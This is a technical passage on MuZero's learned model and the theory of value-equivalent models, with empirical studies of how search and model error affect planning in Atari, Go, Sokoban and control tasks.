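A planner with a learned value function needs to predict what future states are worth, and may not need to predict anything else about them. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit in the last cell. A lamp in the corridor switches on and off at random and affects nothing. A full model has 10 states, because each cell can occur with the lamp on or off, while a model that leaves out the lamp has 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both models give a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ three steps from the exit, and both give moving right as the best action. With 20 lamps, the full model would have more than 5 million states, and the small one would still have 5.

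A person can see that the lamp in the corridor is irrelevant. MuZero is not trained to predict the next state, so it can leave out such details, but it has to learn which ones.

### Three functions

The model in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* consists of three neural networks that learn together. The representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers with no fixed meaning:

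$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

In Atari games, the input is the last 32 video frames and the 32 actions that led to them, and the hidden state is a 6×6 grid with 256 numbers at each position. In chess, the input covers the last 100 positions so that the network can predict draws correctly.

The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state:

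$$r^k,\, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps, and the subscript $t$ counts real ones. The function is deterministic, so it gives a single next hidden state even in a game with random events.

The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value:

$$\mathbf{p}^k,\, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The dynamics function is therefore the forward model, and the prediction function supplies the policy prior and the value estimates for the search.

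### Searching through hidden states

MuZero uses MCTS with a policy prior, and every node of its tree holds a hidden state, starting with $s^0$ at the root. When the pUCT rule selects an untried action, the search calls the dynamics function once, to get a reward and a new hidden state, and the prediction function once, to get a value and a prior for that state. It then updates the average returns along the path as usual. If the path has two steps with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, the new node has a value of 10, and $\gamma = 0.997$, the return for the first action is

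$$0 + 0.997 \times 1 + 0.997^2 \times 10 \approx 10.94$$

None of these steps produces an image or a board position.

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current real position. Deeper in the tree it could consider an illegal move, but its policy network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search can also run past the end of a game. Training treats a finished game as a state that repeats forever, so the network learns to keep predicting the same value.

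### The training targets

MuZero learns from games it has played and stored. It picks a moment $t$ in a stored game, encodes the observations up to that moment, and feeds the dynamics function the next $K = 5$ actions from the game. This produces the hidden states $s^0$ to $s^5$, each with its predictions. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

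$\theta$ stands for the networks' adjustable weights, and the last term penalizes large weights. Each other term compares a prediction with a target from the same moment of the stored game.

| Prediction | Target | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $r^k$ | Observed reward $u_{t+k}$ | The game |
| Value $v^k$, board games | Final result: −1, 0 or 1 | The game |
| Value $v^k$, Atari | The next 10 rewards, plus an estimate of what follows | The game and MuZero's search |
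| Policy $\mathbf{p}^k$ | Share of simulations that each action received, $\pi_{t+k}$ | MuZero's search |

The Atari value target is

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10} \nu_{t+10}$$

where $\nu_{t+10}$ is the value that the search estimated ten steps later.

No term in the loss compares a predicted state with a real one. MuZero could encode the real observation at time $t+5$ with the representation function and compare the result with $s^5$, but the loss contains no such comparison. The two hidden states can be completely different without any penalty, provided that they lead to the same predictions. The loss also has no term for reconstructing the screen or the board. (Later systems added such terms.)

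The hidden state can still carry information about the real one. To predict a good Go move five moves ahead, a network must represent at least roughly where the stones are. Training traces each error back through all the earlier calls to the dynamics function. If a detail at time $t$ helps to predict a reward at $t+5$, training therefore encourages the network to encode it in $s^0$ and preserve it in every state in between.

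Some of the training targets come from MuZero's own search, which uses the model being trained. MuZero can improve this way because a search usually gives a better policy than the prior it starts from. In board games, the final result is the only target that comes from the game itself, because there are no intermediate rewards and MuZero leaves out the reward term.

### Results in 2019 and 2020

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules. In Go, MuZero used a smaller network, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20.

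MuZero set a record at the time on 57 Atari games, which are usually scored so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. Its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned without a forward model. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games and used fewer frames, 20 billion instead of 37.5 billion. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze makes more use of each stored game by searching its positions again with the latest networks. With 200 million frames per game, its median was 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier program at that amount of data.

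MuZero also beat SimPLe, a system that predicts future video frames, in all 36 games with scores for both. This is weak evidence about which kind of model is better, because SimPLe was designed to learn from far less play.

A test on Ms. Pac-Man gives better evidence of where the gains come from. The researchers kept the network size and amount of training the same, but replaced MuZero's training targets with those of a standard model-free method and removed the search. This version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower final score. They suggest that search provides better training targets than the model-free method. MuZero also learned to play well with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the game's eight actions.

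MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where human testers averaged 4,753 points and R2D2 scored 2,061. Rewards in this game are rare. Until an agent finds one, predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere fits its experience perfectly, so the model learns nothing about the game from those two targets.

### Earlier models trained on values

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2013. That method penalises a model for errors in the average value of the next state. Since nobody knows the true value function in advance, the method minimises the worst error across a family of possible value functions. A 2018 version uses the agent's current value estimate instead.

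Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case value error is related to the Wasserstein distance if the candidate functions cannot change faster than a fixed rate between nearby states. This distance measures how much probability a model misplaces and how far that probability would have to move to correct the mistake. Unlike the L1 distance in the simulation lemma, it therefore counts probability placed near the correct state as a smaller mistake than probability placed far from it.

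In *The Predictron* (2016), Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a model to predict values without using real states as targets. From an internal state, the model repeatedly produces a reward, a discount and another internal state, then combines the results into an estimate of the return. Training compares only this estimate with the actual outcome. An imagined step doesn't have to match a real one, so the model could jump to the end of a corridor in a single step. In one test, the network had to predict which cells of a 13×13 maze a fixed policy would visit. It learned to build up the route piece by piece from the starting point, although its training examples showed only completed routes. In harder maze tests and a simulated game of pool, it predicted values more accurately than ordinary deep networks. However, the Predictron has no actions, so it can evaluate a fixed policy but cannot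 choose between alternatives.

Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, added actions. Their network predicts the reward and value that would follow each action, and chooses an action by looking a few steps ahead. Randomness in a navigation task hurt its performance less than that of a similar network that predicted observations. It also outperformed DQN, a standard model-free method, on several Atari games. In one example, where the agent had 20 steps to collect as many objects as it could, DQN collected five and the value prediction network collected six, the most possible. MuZero added a learned policy and a much stronger search.

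### Value equivalence

None of this explains when a model that ignores the next state is good enough. Grimm and colleagues addressed the question in their 2020 paper with a formal condition, value equivalence. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

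Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update with the model's rewards $\tilde r$ and transitions $\tilde p$. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

If a planner performs only these updates, it gets the same results from the model as from the environment.

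In the corridor, suppose $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function that depends on the cell but not on the lamp. The five-state model gives the correct update for all of them. If a planner starts with all values at zero and repeatedly applies the best action's update, its value function stays in $\mathcal{V}$, because each cell gets the same value whether the lamp is on or off. The planner therefore finds the true optimal values.

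Now add a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Its true update includes $\gamma$ times the probability that the lamp will be on at the next step. An equivalent model must get that probability right, which rules out the five-state model.

### Why larger sets leave fewer models

Every function added to $\mathcal{V}$ is another condition for the model to meet. If the model has the correct rewards and $\Pi$ includes every policy, then for each state $s$ and action $a$ each function $v$ gives one equation:

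$$\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

With $n$ states, each state and action has $n$ unknown probabilities, so $n$ independent equations determine them all. A function that is a weighted sum of others adds no new constraint, because a model that is right for $u$ and $v$ is also right for $2u + 3v$.

The same is true of policies. If a model is right for "always go left" and "always go right", it's right for every policy that mixes the two, including one that chooses differently in each state. So making a model right for as many policies as there are actions can be enough to make it right for all policies.

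Grimm and colleagues put a limit on how much freedom remains. For $|S|$ states, a set of $|A|$ policies that covers all the actions, and $k$ independent functions, the acceptable transition models form a set of dimension at most

$$|S|\,|A|\,\big(|S| - k\big)$$

The dimension is roughly the number of transition probabilities that can still vary freely. For the corridor with its lamp, which has 10 states and 2 actions, the limit is $200 - 20k$. Each new independent function lowers it by 20, so with 10 such functions it reaches zero and only the true transitions remain. If $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal{V}$ all functions, the true model, including its rewards, is the only equivalent one. In that case, a network that cannot represent the true model cannot represent any equivalent model.

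### A prediction that is right only on average

Value equivalence allows a model to predict a state that cannot occur. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to state A, which is worth 0, or state B, which is worth 1, but the model always predicts state C, which is worth 0.5. The average value of the next state is 0.5 in both the environment and the model, so the model is equivalent for this value function. It remains equivalent if we multiply all the values by a constant or add a constant to them.

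The model can be wrong for other functions. Suppose a better policy can also get a return of 1 from A, so that A and B are both worth 1, while C is still worth 0.5. The true average is now 1, but the model still gives 0.5. If a safe alternative worth 0.6 is available, an agent that relies on the model will choose it and lose 0.4. The model is also wrong for the squares of the original values, because the average of $0^2$ and $1^2$ is 0.5, but the square of C's value is 0.25. The model therefore contains no information about risk, even where it predicts the average perfectly.

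The error matters for MuZero because its dynamics function gives only one next hidden state. That state can contain information about both outcomes, but the search cannot branch on which of them happened.

### The case for spending capacity on decisions

The strongest argument for reward-relevant models is that models have limited capacity. A perfect model would predict both states and values correctly, so the choice of training target matters most when a model can't be perfect. A single Atari frame at MuZero's input resolution contains 27,648 numbers, and most real environments are far more complicated, so a model of practical size will get some of this wrong. Training it to predict the next state accurately can leave errors that lead to bad decisions (objective mismatch), while training it to predict values tends to leave the errors where they affect values least.

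In the DeepMind web article *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) compare MuZero's approach to preparing for rain, when it helps more to know that an umbrella keeps a person dry than to model the pattern of raindrops.

An example in Grimm and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how choosing the wrong target can lead to the wrong action. The example has three states, and every arrival in $s_1$ gives a reward of 1. The agent always returns to $s_1$ from $s_2$ and $s_3$. From $s_1$, it chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, which lead to the three states with different probabilities. The best action is the one more likely to keep it in $s_1$.

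The model has one adjustable number per action and must give $s_1$ and $s_3$ the same probability. Maximum likelihood picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Value-equivalent training uses a function that is 1 in $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere, which is enough because $s_2$ and $s_3$ always have the same value.

| Next state from $s_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
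| Action $a$, true | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Action $a$, maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Action $a$, value-equivalent training | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Action $b$, true and in both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Neither model can represent action $a$ exactly. The maximum-likelihood model predicts that $a$ stays in $s_1$ less often than $b$, so the planner picks $b$. Value-equivalent training gets as close to 0.6 as it can, and the planner correctly picks $a$. In the long run, $a$ earns about 0.71 per step and $b$ earns about 0.63. Yet the value-equivalent model of $a$ has the larger L1 error, 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the maximum-likelihood model.

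Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood may pick a different model even when the agent could represent an exactly equivalent one.

### A test against maximum likelihood

Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in Four Rooms, a grid of 68 cells with a reward in one corner, where 10% of moves go in a different, randomly chosen direction. They recorded a million transitions of random play and trained models on them, limiting each model's capacity by routing its transitions through a small number of intermediate groups. With 10 groups, a model has 1,360 table entries per action instead of the 4,624 in a full table. They then computed the best policy in each model and evaluated it in the true environment.

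Policies from the value-equivalent models did better at every capacity shown, and their advantage was greatest when capacity was lowest. The result was similar in Catch, a 250-state game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball.

The comparison gave value-equivalent training extra information. Its functions were the value functions of randomly chosen policies, which the researchers had computed exactly from the true environment, and an agent that had to learn a model could not compute them that way. But a second set of tests used functions that the agent could represent itself, which required no knowledge of the environment. Value-equivalent training again did better overall, including on a pole-balancing task with neural networks.

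The second set of tests follows from a special case in which an agent's value function gives the same value to every state within a group. The agent then can't benefit from knowing which state in the group comes next, so a model that correctly predicts the transitions between groups gives that agent the same value updates as the true model.

### Proper value equivalence

Someone using value equivalence still has to choose the functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed that choice by using only the value functions of the policies themselves. A model is proper value equivalent for $\Pi$ if every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment:

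$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every state } s$$

This condition comes from comparing the results of $k$ successive Bellman updates and letting $k$ grow. Each update multiplies the influence of the starting function by $\gamma$, so in the limit only the policy's own value remains. The condition can also be checked with a single update. For each policy, the model's Bellman update must leave the true value function unchanged.

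Proper value equivalence allows larger errors in the transitions. Number the corridor's cells 1 to 5, with the exit in cell 5. Suppose a model predicts that moving right from cell 3 leads straight to the exit with a reward of 0.9. The move actually leads to cell 4 with no reward, and the next move gives a reward of 1. Under the policy "always go right", cell 3 is worth 0.9 in both the model and the real corridor, and the model also gives all the other cells the right values. The model is therefore proper value equivalent for this policy, but it is not value equivalent for all functions. For example, if every state is assigned a value of zero, the true update for cell 3 is 0 and the model's update is 0.9.

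The model fails if we add the policy "go right, except in cell 4, where you go left". In the environment, an agent following this policy moves between cells 3 and 4 forever, so cell 3 is worth 0. In the model it is still worth 0.9. Adding policies rules out models here too, but more than one model can remain even with all policies. In a version of Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues found a model in which every policy had the correct value, even though the model contained many diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow.

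### Why this is enough for optimal planning

The proof takes one line. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the environment and $\tilde\pi$ the best one in the model. If the model gives both policies their true values, then

$$v_{\pi^*} = \tilde v_{\pi^*} \le \tilde v_{\tilde\pi} = v_{\tilde\pi}$$

The two equalities hold because the model is proper value equivalent, and the inequality holds because $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The planner's policy is therefore at least as good as the best policy in the real environment. Both value errors in the earlier breakdown of a planner's loss are zero in this case.

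The set $\Pi$ doesn't need to include policies that choose at random, because every finite environment has an optimal deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues show that requiring correct values only for deterministic policies can make more models acceptable. In their experiments with models of limited capacity, this weaker requirement led to better planning.

In general, however, $\Pi$ must include every deterministic policy. If it leaves one out, that policy might be the only optimal one, and the model could undervalue it. The corridor with its lamp has 1,024 deterministic policies, and a game like Go has too many to list.

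The corridor shows that a smaller set of policies is sometimes enough. One of the 1,024 policies is "go right only when the lamp is on". Its value depends on how often the lamp switches, so the five-state model cannot be value-equivalent for it. But the planner can never choose this policy, because its model has no lamp. It chooses among policies that ignore the lamp. The model gives all of these the correct values, and one of them is optimal in the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the state has no effect on the value of any policy in $\Pi$, a proper value-equivalent model can predict anything for that part.

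### What MuZero's loss guarantees

In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues also connect the theory to MuZero. They show that a simplified version of its loss limits the model's value error for one policy, the policy $\pi$ that MuZero is currently following:

$$\big\| v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\|^2_{d_\pi} \;\le\; C \;\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K} \big(z_{t+k} - v^k\big)^2 + \big(u_{t+k} - r^k\big)^2\right]$$

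The left side measures how much the policy's true values change after $K$ applications of the model's Bellman update. For a proper value-equivalent model, they would not change at all. The right side is a constant times MuZero's average loss for values and rewards. Both sides average over states using $d_\pi$, which weights each state by how often the policy visits it.

The derivation simplifies MuZero in several ways. It leaves out the policy term and uses squared errors throughout, although the Atari version of MuZero uses a different loss. It also assumes that the search's value estimates equal those of the value network, and that the training data come from the current policy.

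The remaining assumption is that the value network's largest error in any state is at most $g$ times its typical error over the states the policy visits, for some fixed number $g$. This may be a demanding assumption, although Grimm and colleagues call it modest. If the network is wrong only in a state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps, $g$ must be at least 100. If the policy never visits that state, no value of $g$ is large enough.

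The constant $C$ is also large. With MuZero's Atari settings ($K = 5$, ten rewards in each value target and $\gamma = 0.997$), their formula gives about 4,800 even when $g$ is 1, its smallest possible value. An average loss of 0.01 would then allow a typical value error of about 7. Most of the constant comes from the value target, which is largely the network's own later estimate. If the network overestimates every state by 10, the target is also too high by about 9.7, so the loss reflects a difference of only 0.3. In a random environment, the loss can't reach zero because individual returns vary around their average.

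So the bound explains why reducing MuZero's loss tends to produce a useful model, but it doesn't show that a trained MuZero model is accurate enough to plan with. It covers only the current policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. It doesn't cover actions that a search considers but the current policy would not take.

The policy term that the derivation leaves out may help. Grimm and colleagues (2020) treat the probability of each action as one more function of the state that the model must predict. They suggest that training with a greater variety of policies and functions may explain why MuZero gets stronger results than the Predictron and the value prediction network.

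Grimm and colleagues tested whether covering more policies helps. They stored MuZero's past policies with their value functions, and added a loss term that trained the model to predict those values too. Over 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount. Their baseline learned only from games played by its current policy. Standard MuZero also trains on stored games from older policies, which may already provide some of the same benefit.

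## What happens when MuZero's model is searched in new ways

Researchers have measured how well MuZero's model predicts the results of actions outside the current policy, and how well MuZero plays when it uses the model with a different search.

### Predicting rewards for unfamiliar actions

For *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. At various points in training, they ran the same actions through the learned model and the true environment and compared the discounted rewards. They left out the value network because its estimates could have hidden the model's errors.

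The researchers first tested the model on actions from MuZero's own behaviour. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with every added step, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same rollout lengths MuZero had trained on. Its model was therefore not value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

They then tried every action sequence of a fixed length. In Cart Pole, which has two actions, there are 256 sequences of eight steps. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This happened in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training.

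Many of those sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so errors on them might not matter much. Errors on good policies that MuZero has not learned yet are more serious. The researchers used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the early models made large errors on later policies. A deeper search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict a higher value for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

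### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues next replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. After some training, this search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search in the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

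A uniform prior makes a search harder even when the model is perfect, because the search has to try more sequences. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one of $A$ actions moves the agent forward at each step and any other action ends its chance of a reward. If a planner samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ steps, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

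$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, this is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten steps.

The runs in the true environment help to separate this problem from model error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the policy prior with a uniform one hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true one, and extra simulations did not close the gap as quickly. He et al. concluded that the prior both saves time and keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. To check this, they measured the model's errors on the trajectories that the search simulated in Cart Pole early in training, and found smaller errors with the policy prior than with the uniform one.

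Even with the policy prior, searching the learned model had limited benefits. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander it improved on the policy alone, but by much less than searching the true environment did. In Breakout it never beat the policy.

This test is harsher than MuZero's normal use. The researchers allowed plans of up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, although the models had trained on rollouts of only 10, 10 and 5 steps. When MuZero searched as usual, with the value network, it played substantially better than it did with its policy alone throughout training. The experiment shows that the model cannot support long searches by itself, but an ordinary search may still get useful information from a few predicted steps.

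### Which uses of search matter

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves at test time. Hamrick and colleagues removed each of these uses separately in eight tasks. They set a random policy's score to 0% and full MuZero's to 100%.

The simplest variant looked only one step ahead when producing targets and never used search to choose a move, and its median score was 46.7%. Full search raised the median to 68.5% when used only for the targets, and to 66.7% when used only to choose moves during training. Using it for both raised the median to 90.3%, still with no search at test time. Adding search at test time gives full MuZero, which scores 100%.

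| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Cheetah (run) | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Humanoid (stand up) | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Minipacman (simplified Ms. Pacman) | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
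| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |

Most of MuZero's advantage over the one-step variant therefore came from search during training. In six of the eight tasks, the trained policy kept at least 87% of the full score when it played without search. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. In Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, with search at test time, but only 40% without it.

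Some of the improvement from 46.7% to the higher scores may have come from the models' training and not from the search. The one-step variant's model was trained to predict one step ahead, while all the others were trained to predict five.

### Deeper and larger searches

Hamrick and colleagues also tested how search depth during training affected the resulting policy. Two-step trees worked surprisingly well in Go and reasonably well in Sokoban. Deeper trees still improved the policy in those two games, as well as in Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but made it worse in Minipacman. Depth had no clear effect in the other three tasks.

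More simulations per move during training generally helped, but too many hurt performance in many of the tasks. At test time, trained agents ran up to 625 simulations per move, compared with the usual 10 to 50 for the tasks tested, which did not include Go. Performance improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and got worse in Minipacman. Across the tasks, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below the score with the usual number.

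Compounding model errors could explain this loss, so they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. Large searches then did better than before, but 25, 125 or 625 simulations raised the median by only about 2 points over normal MuZero. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations. However, the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't see on the screen, so even a very good learned model might not produce the same gain.

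*IMWM* (2026) tested a different kind of planner, which used CEM to bring a predicted internal state close to a goal. Replacing its learned predictor with the true dynamics also barely improved the results, and made them worse on one task. The test kept the number of samples and the scoring rule the same, so a larger search or a better rule might have made more use of the accurate predictions.

In Minipacman, Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that performance dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator instead helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but agents using it still scored much lower than agents trained directly on the new kind of maze. At 3,125 simulations, scores fell even with the simulator.

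### Breadth-first search and the value function

The worst failure came when Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model. The simulator makes no prediction errors, so the remaining source of error was the value function.

Hamrick and colleagues' version of Sokoban has five actions, so breadth-first search can try each one once in five simulations. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value. This agent did much worse than one that followed the policy without searching. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function is less accurate after actions the policy rarely takes. MCTS with a prior seldom tries those actions, but breadth-first search tries them all.

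Even a low rate of such errors would ruin a Sokoban agent. Suppose that one of five actions is correct, and that the value function has an independent 2% chance of overrating each of the other four enough to rank it above the correct one. The agent would then pick a wrong action on about 8% of its moves. Over a 30-move solution, it would have a 91% chance of making at least one mistake, and some of those mistakes would leave a box stuck.

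The breadth-first search was also more sensitive than MCTS to a single bad estimate, because it passed the highest value it found up the tree, while MCTS passes up averages. If nine states below an action have estimated values of 0.2 and a tenth has a mistaken value of 1, the maximum is 1 but the average is 0.28.

He et al. removed the value network and found that the model failed on unfamiliar actions. The value function also failed on these actions when Hamrick et al. removed the model's errors. The policy prior protects MuZero from both problems, so replacing it with a broader search might require improving both the model and the value function.

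More recent work by Chang and colleagues supports the concern about values. They compared TD-MPC2, a leading method that searches a learned model three steps ahead, with MR.Q, which trains a similar model but does not search it. They then added the same search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the simulated control tasks and consistently made MR.Q worse, although their learned models were about equally accurate.

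Their explanation is that the value function learns to evaluate the actions a policy network chooses, while the search tends to select different actions whose values are overestimated. They trained several value functions and had the search use the lowest estimate. With this change, search became useful, and a single set of settings gave strong results on more than 50 tasks. The tasks involve continuous control and the search method is different, so this remedy may not work for breadth-first search in Sokoban.

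### Adding a target for the observation

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether the lack of a target for the next state mattered by training versions of MuZero that also had to reconstruct the observation, in Minipacman, Sokoban, Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. The final scores were mostly about the same as without reconstruction, and so was the relative importance of the different uses of search.

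With the extra reconstruction target, performance began to rise sooner in every task except Humanoid. Reconstruction also let the variant that used search only for its training targets earn reward in Acrobot, which it had never done before. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that reconstruction makes the model more accurate without changing the role of planning. They did not repeat the breadth-first test with these models, which might work better with an unfamiliar search.

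### Why inaccurate hidden states may do little harm

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. To inspect the states used in search, they also trained a decoder that turns hidden states back into images or boards. The decoded boards stayed accurate for several imagined steps but were blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball or the ghosts were often blurry or missing, sometimes before the model had predicted any steps.

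The search in Gomoku included impossible positions, such as those where a player had placed a stone on an occupied point or kept playing after the game was over. Their decoded boards were blurry, but the predicted values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game, so the search still identified the right winner.

Guei and colleagues argue that MCTS also reduces errors by averaging. In Go, the model's value estimates became less accurate further into a rollout, but some were too high and others too low, so an average over 15 or 30 steps had a much smaller error than a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors mostly went in one direction, although they stayed within a limited range.

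Averaging reduces errors only when they differ from one another. If 16 estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, but if all 16 are too high by 0.4, so is their average. The researchers measured these errors on games that MuZero had played, but a search that tries unusual actions might encounter errors that do not cancel.

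Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse after thousands of simulations. This fits the results of Hamrick and colleagues, and MuZero's original tests, in which extra search helped far more in Go than in Atari games.

### MuZero and the local models in Sokoban

Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero solved 97% of Sokoban levels. Dockhorn and colleagues' planner, using the local model that got 99.97% of cells right, put an average of only 0.80 boxes on targets in their hard levels. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that a model trained on rewards, values and policies is better for planning than one that predicts nearly every cell correctly.

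- **Training data.** The local models learned from at most 100,000 steps of random play. MuZero's training used 300,000 updates with 2,048 samples each, or about 614 million samples. They came from its own improving play.
- **Policy and value.** MuZero's policy solved 85% of levels with no search at test time. The local models' planner had neither a learned policy nor a learned value function.
- **Levels and scores.** The experiments used different sets of levels. One counted solved levels and the other counted boxes.

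The amount and kind of training make a large difference even among MuZero agents. *Thinker* (2023) compared several methods on Sokoban. After 50 million frames, MuZero was among the baselines that solved at most 45% of levels, while DRC, a network that learns to play without an explicit forward model, solved 93%.

MuZero also has no accuracy figure to compare with 99.97%, because its hidden state has no cells to check. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same play, then test them on the same levels with the same search and equally good policies and value functions. The existing results do show that an accurate model isn't enough to play Sokoban well, since Dockhorn and colleagues' planner and Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search both played badly even with perfect models.

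### Lookahead or a better representation

These experiments have led to a disagreement about what MuZero's model contributes. One view is that MuZero finds good actions by using the model to predict their consequences. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly because training it makes the network encode useful features of the current state, which improve the policy and value estimates whether or not a search uses the model's predictions.

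MR.Q shows that a dynamics model can be useful without being searched. It trains the model purely to improve its representation, and it performs well. This view also fits the findings that search at test time helped only a little in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks and that a perfect simulator brought little benefit.

But representation cannot explain all the results. In Sokoban, two of Hamrick and colleagues' variants trained a model to predict five steps ahead. The one that used a full search to compute its targets reached 69.4% of MuZero's score. The other, which used search to choose its training moves but looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, scored 0%. Training a five-step model was therefore not enough, and MuZero needed deeper search to produce good targets. Search at test time also made a large difference in Go and Acrobot.

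How much search contributes appears to depend on the task. MuZero's search can look ahead usefully when it stays close to the policy's usual actions. In many tasks, the policy learns most of what the search finds during training, so search may add little by the end. Gains from searching at test time would then be a poor measure of how much lookahead contributed overall.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether MuZero's imagined moves match what it does next. They trained a separate network to predict its next five moves in Sokoban. Given the current state and action, the network got all five right 40% of the time. Adding the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most as an input raised this to 87%. The rollouts may match MuZero's behaviour partly because the same policy guides both the search and the real moves,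 which would happen even if the search rarely changed a decision. Chung and colleagues had also trained MuZero's model to predict the full state, so the result may not hold for the standard version.

### Planning inside the network

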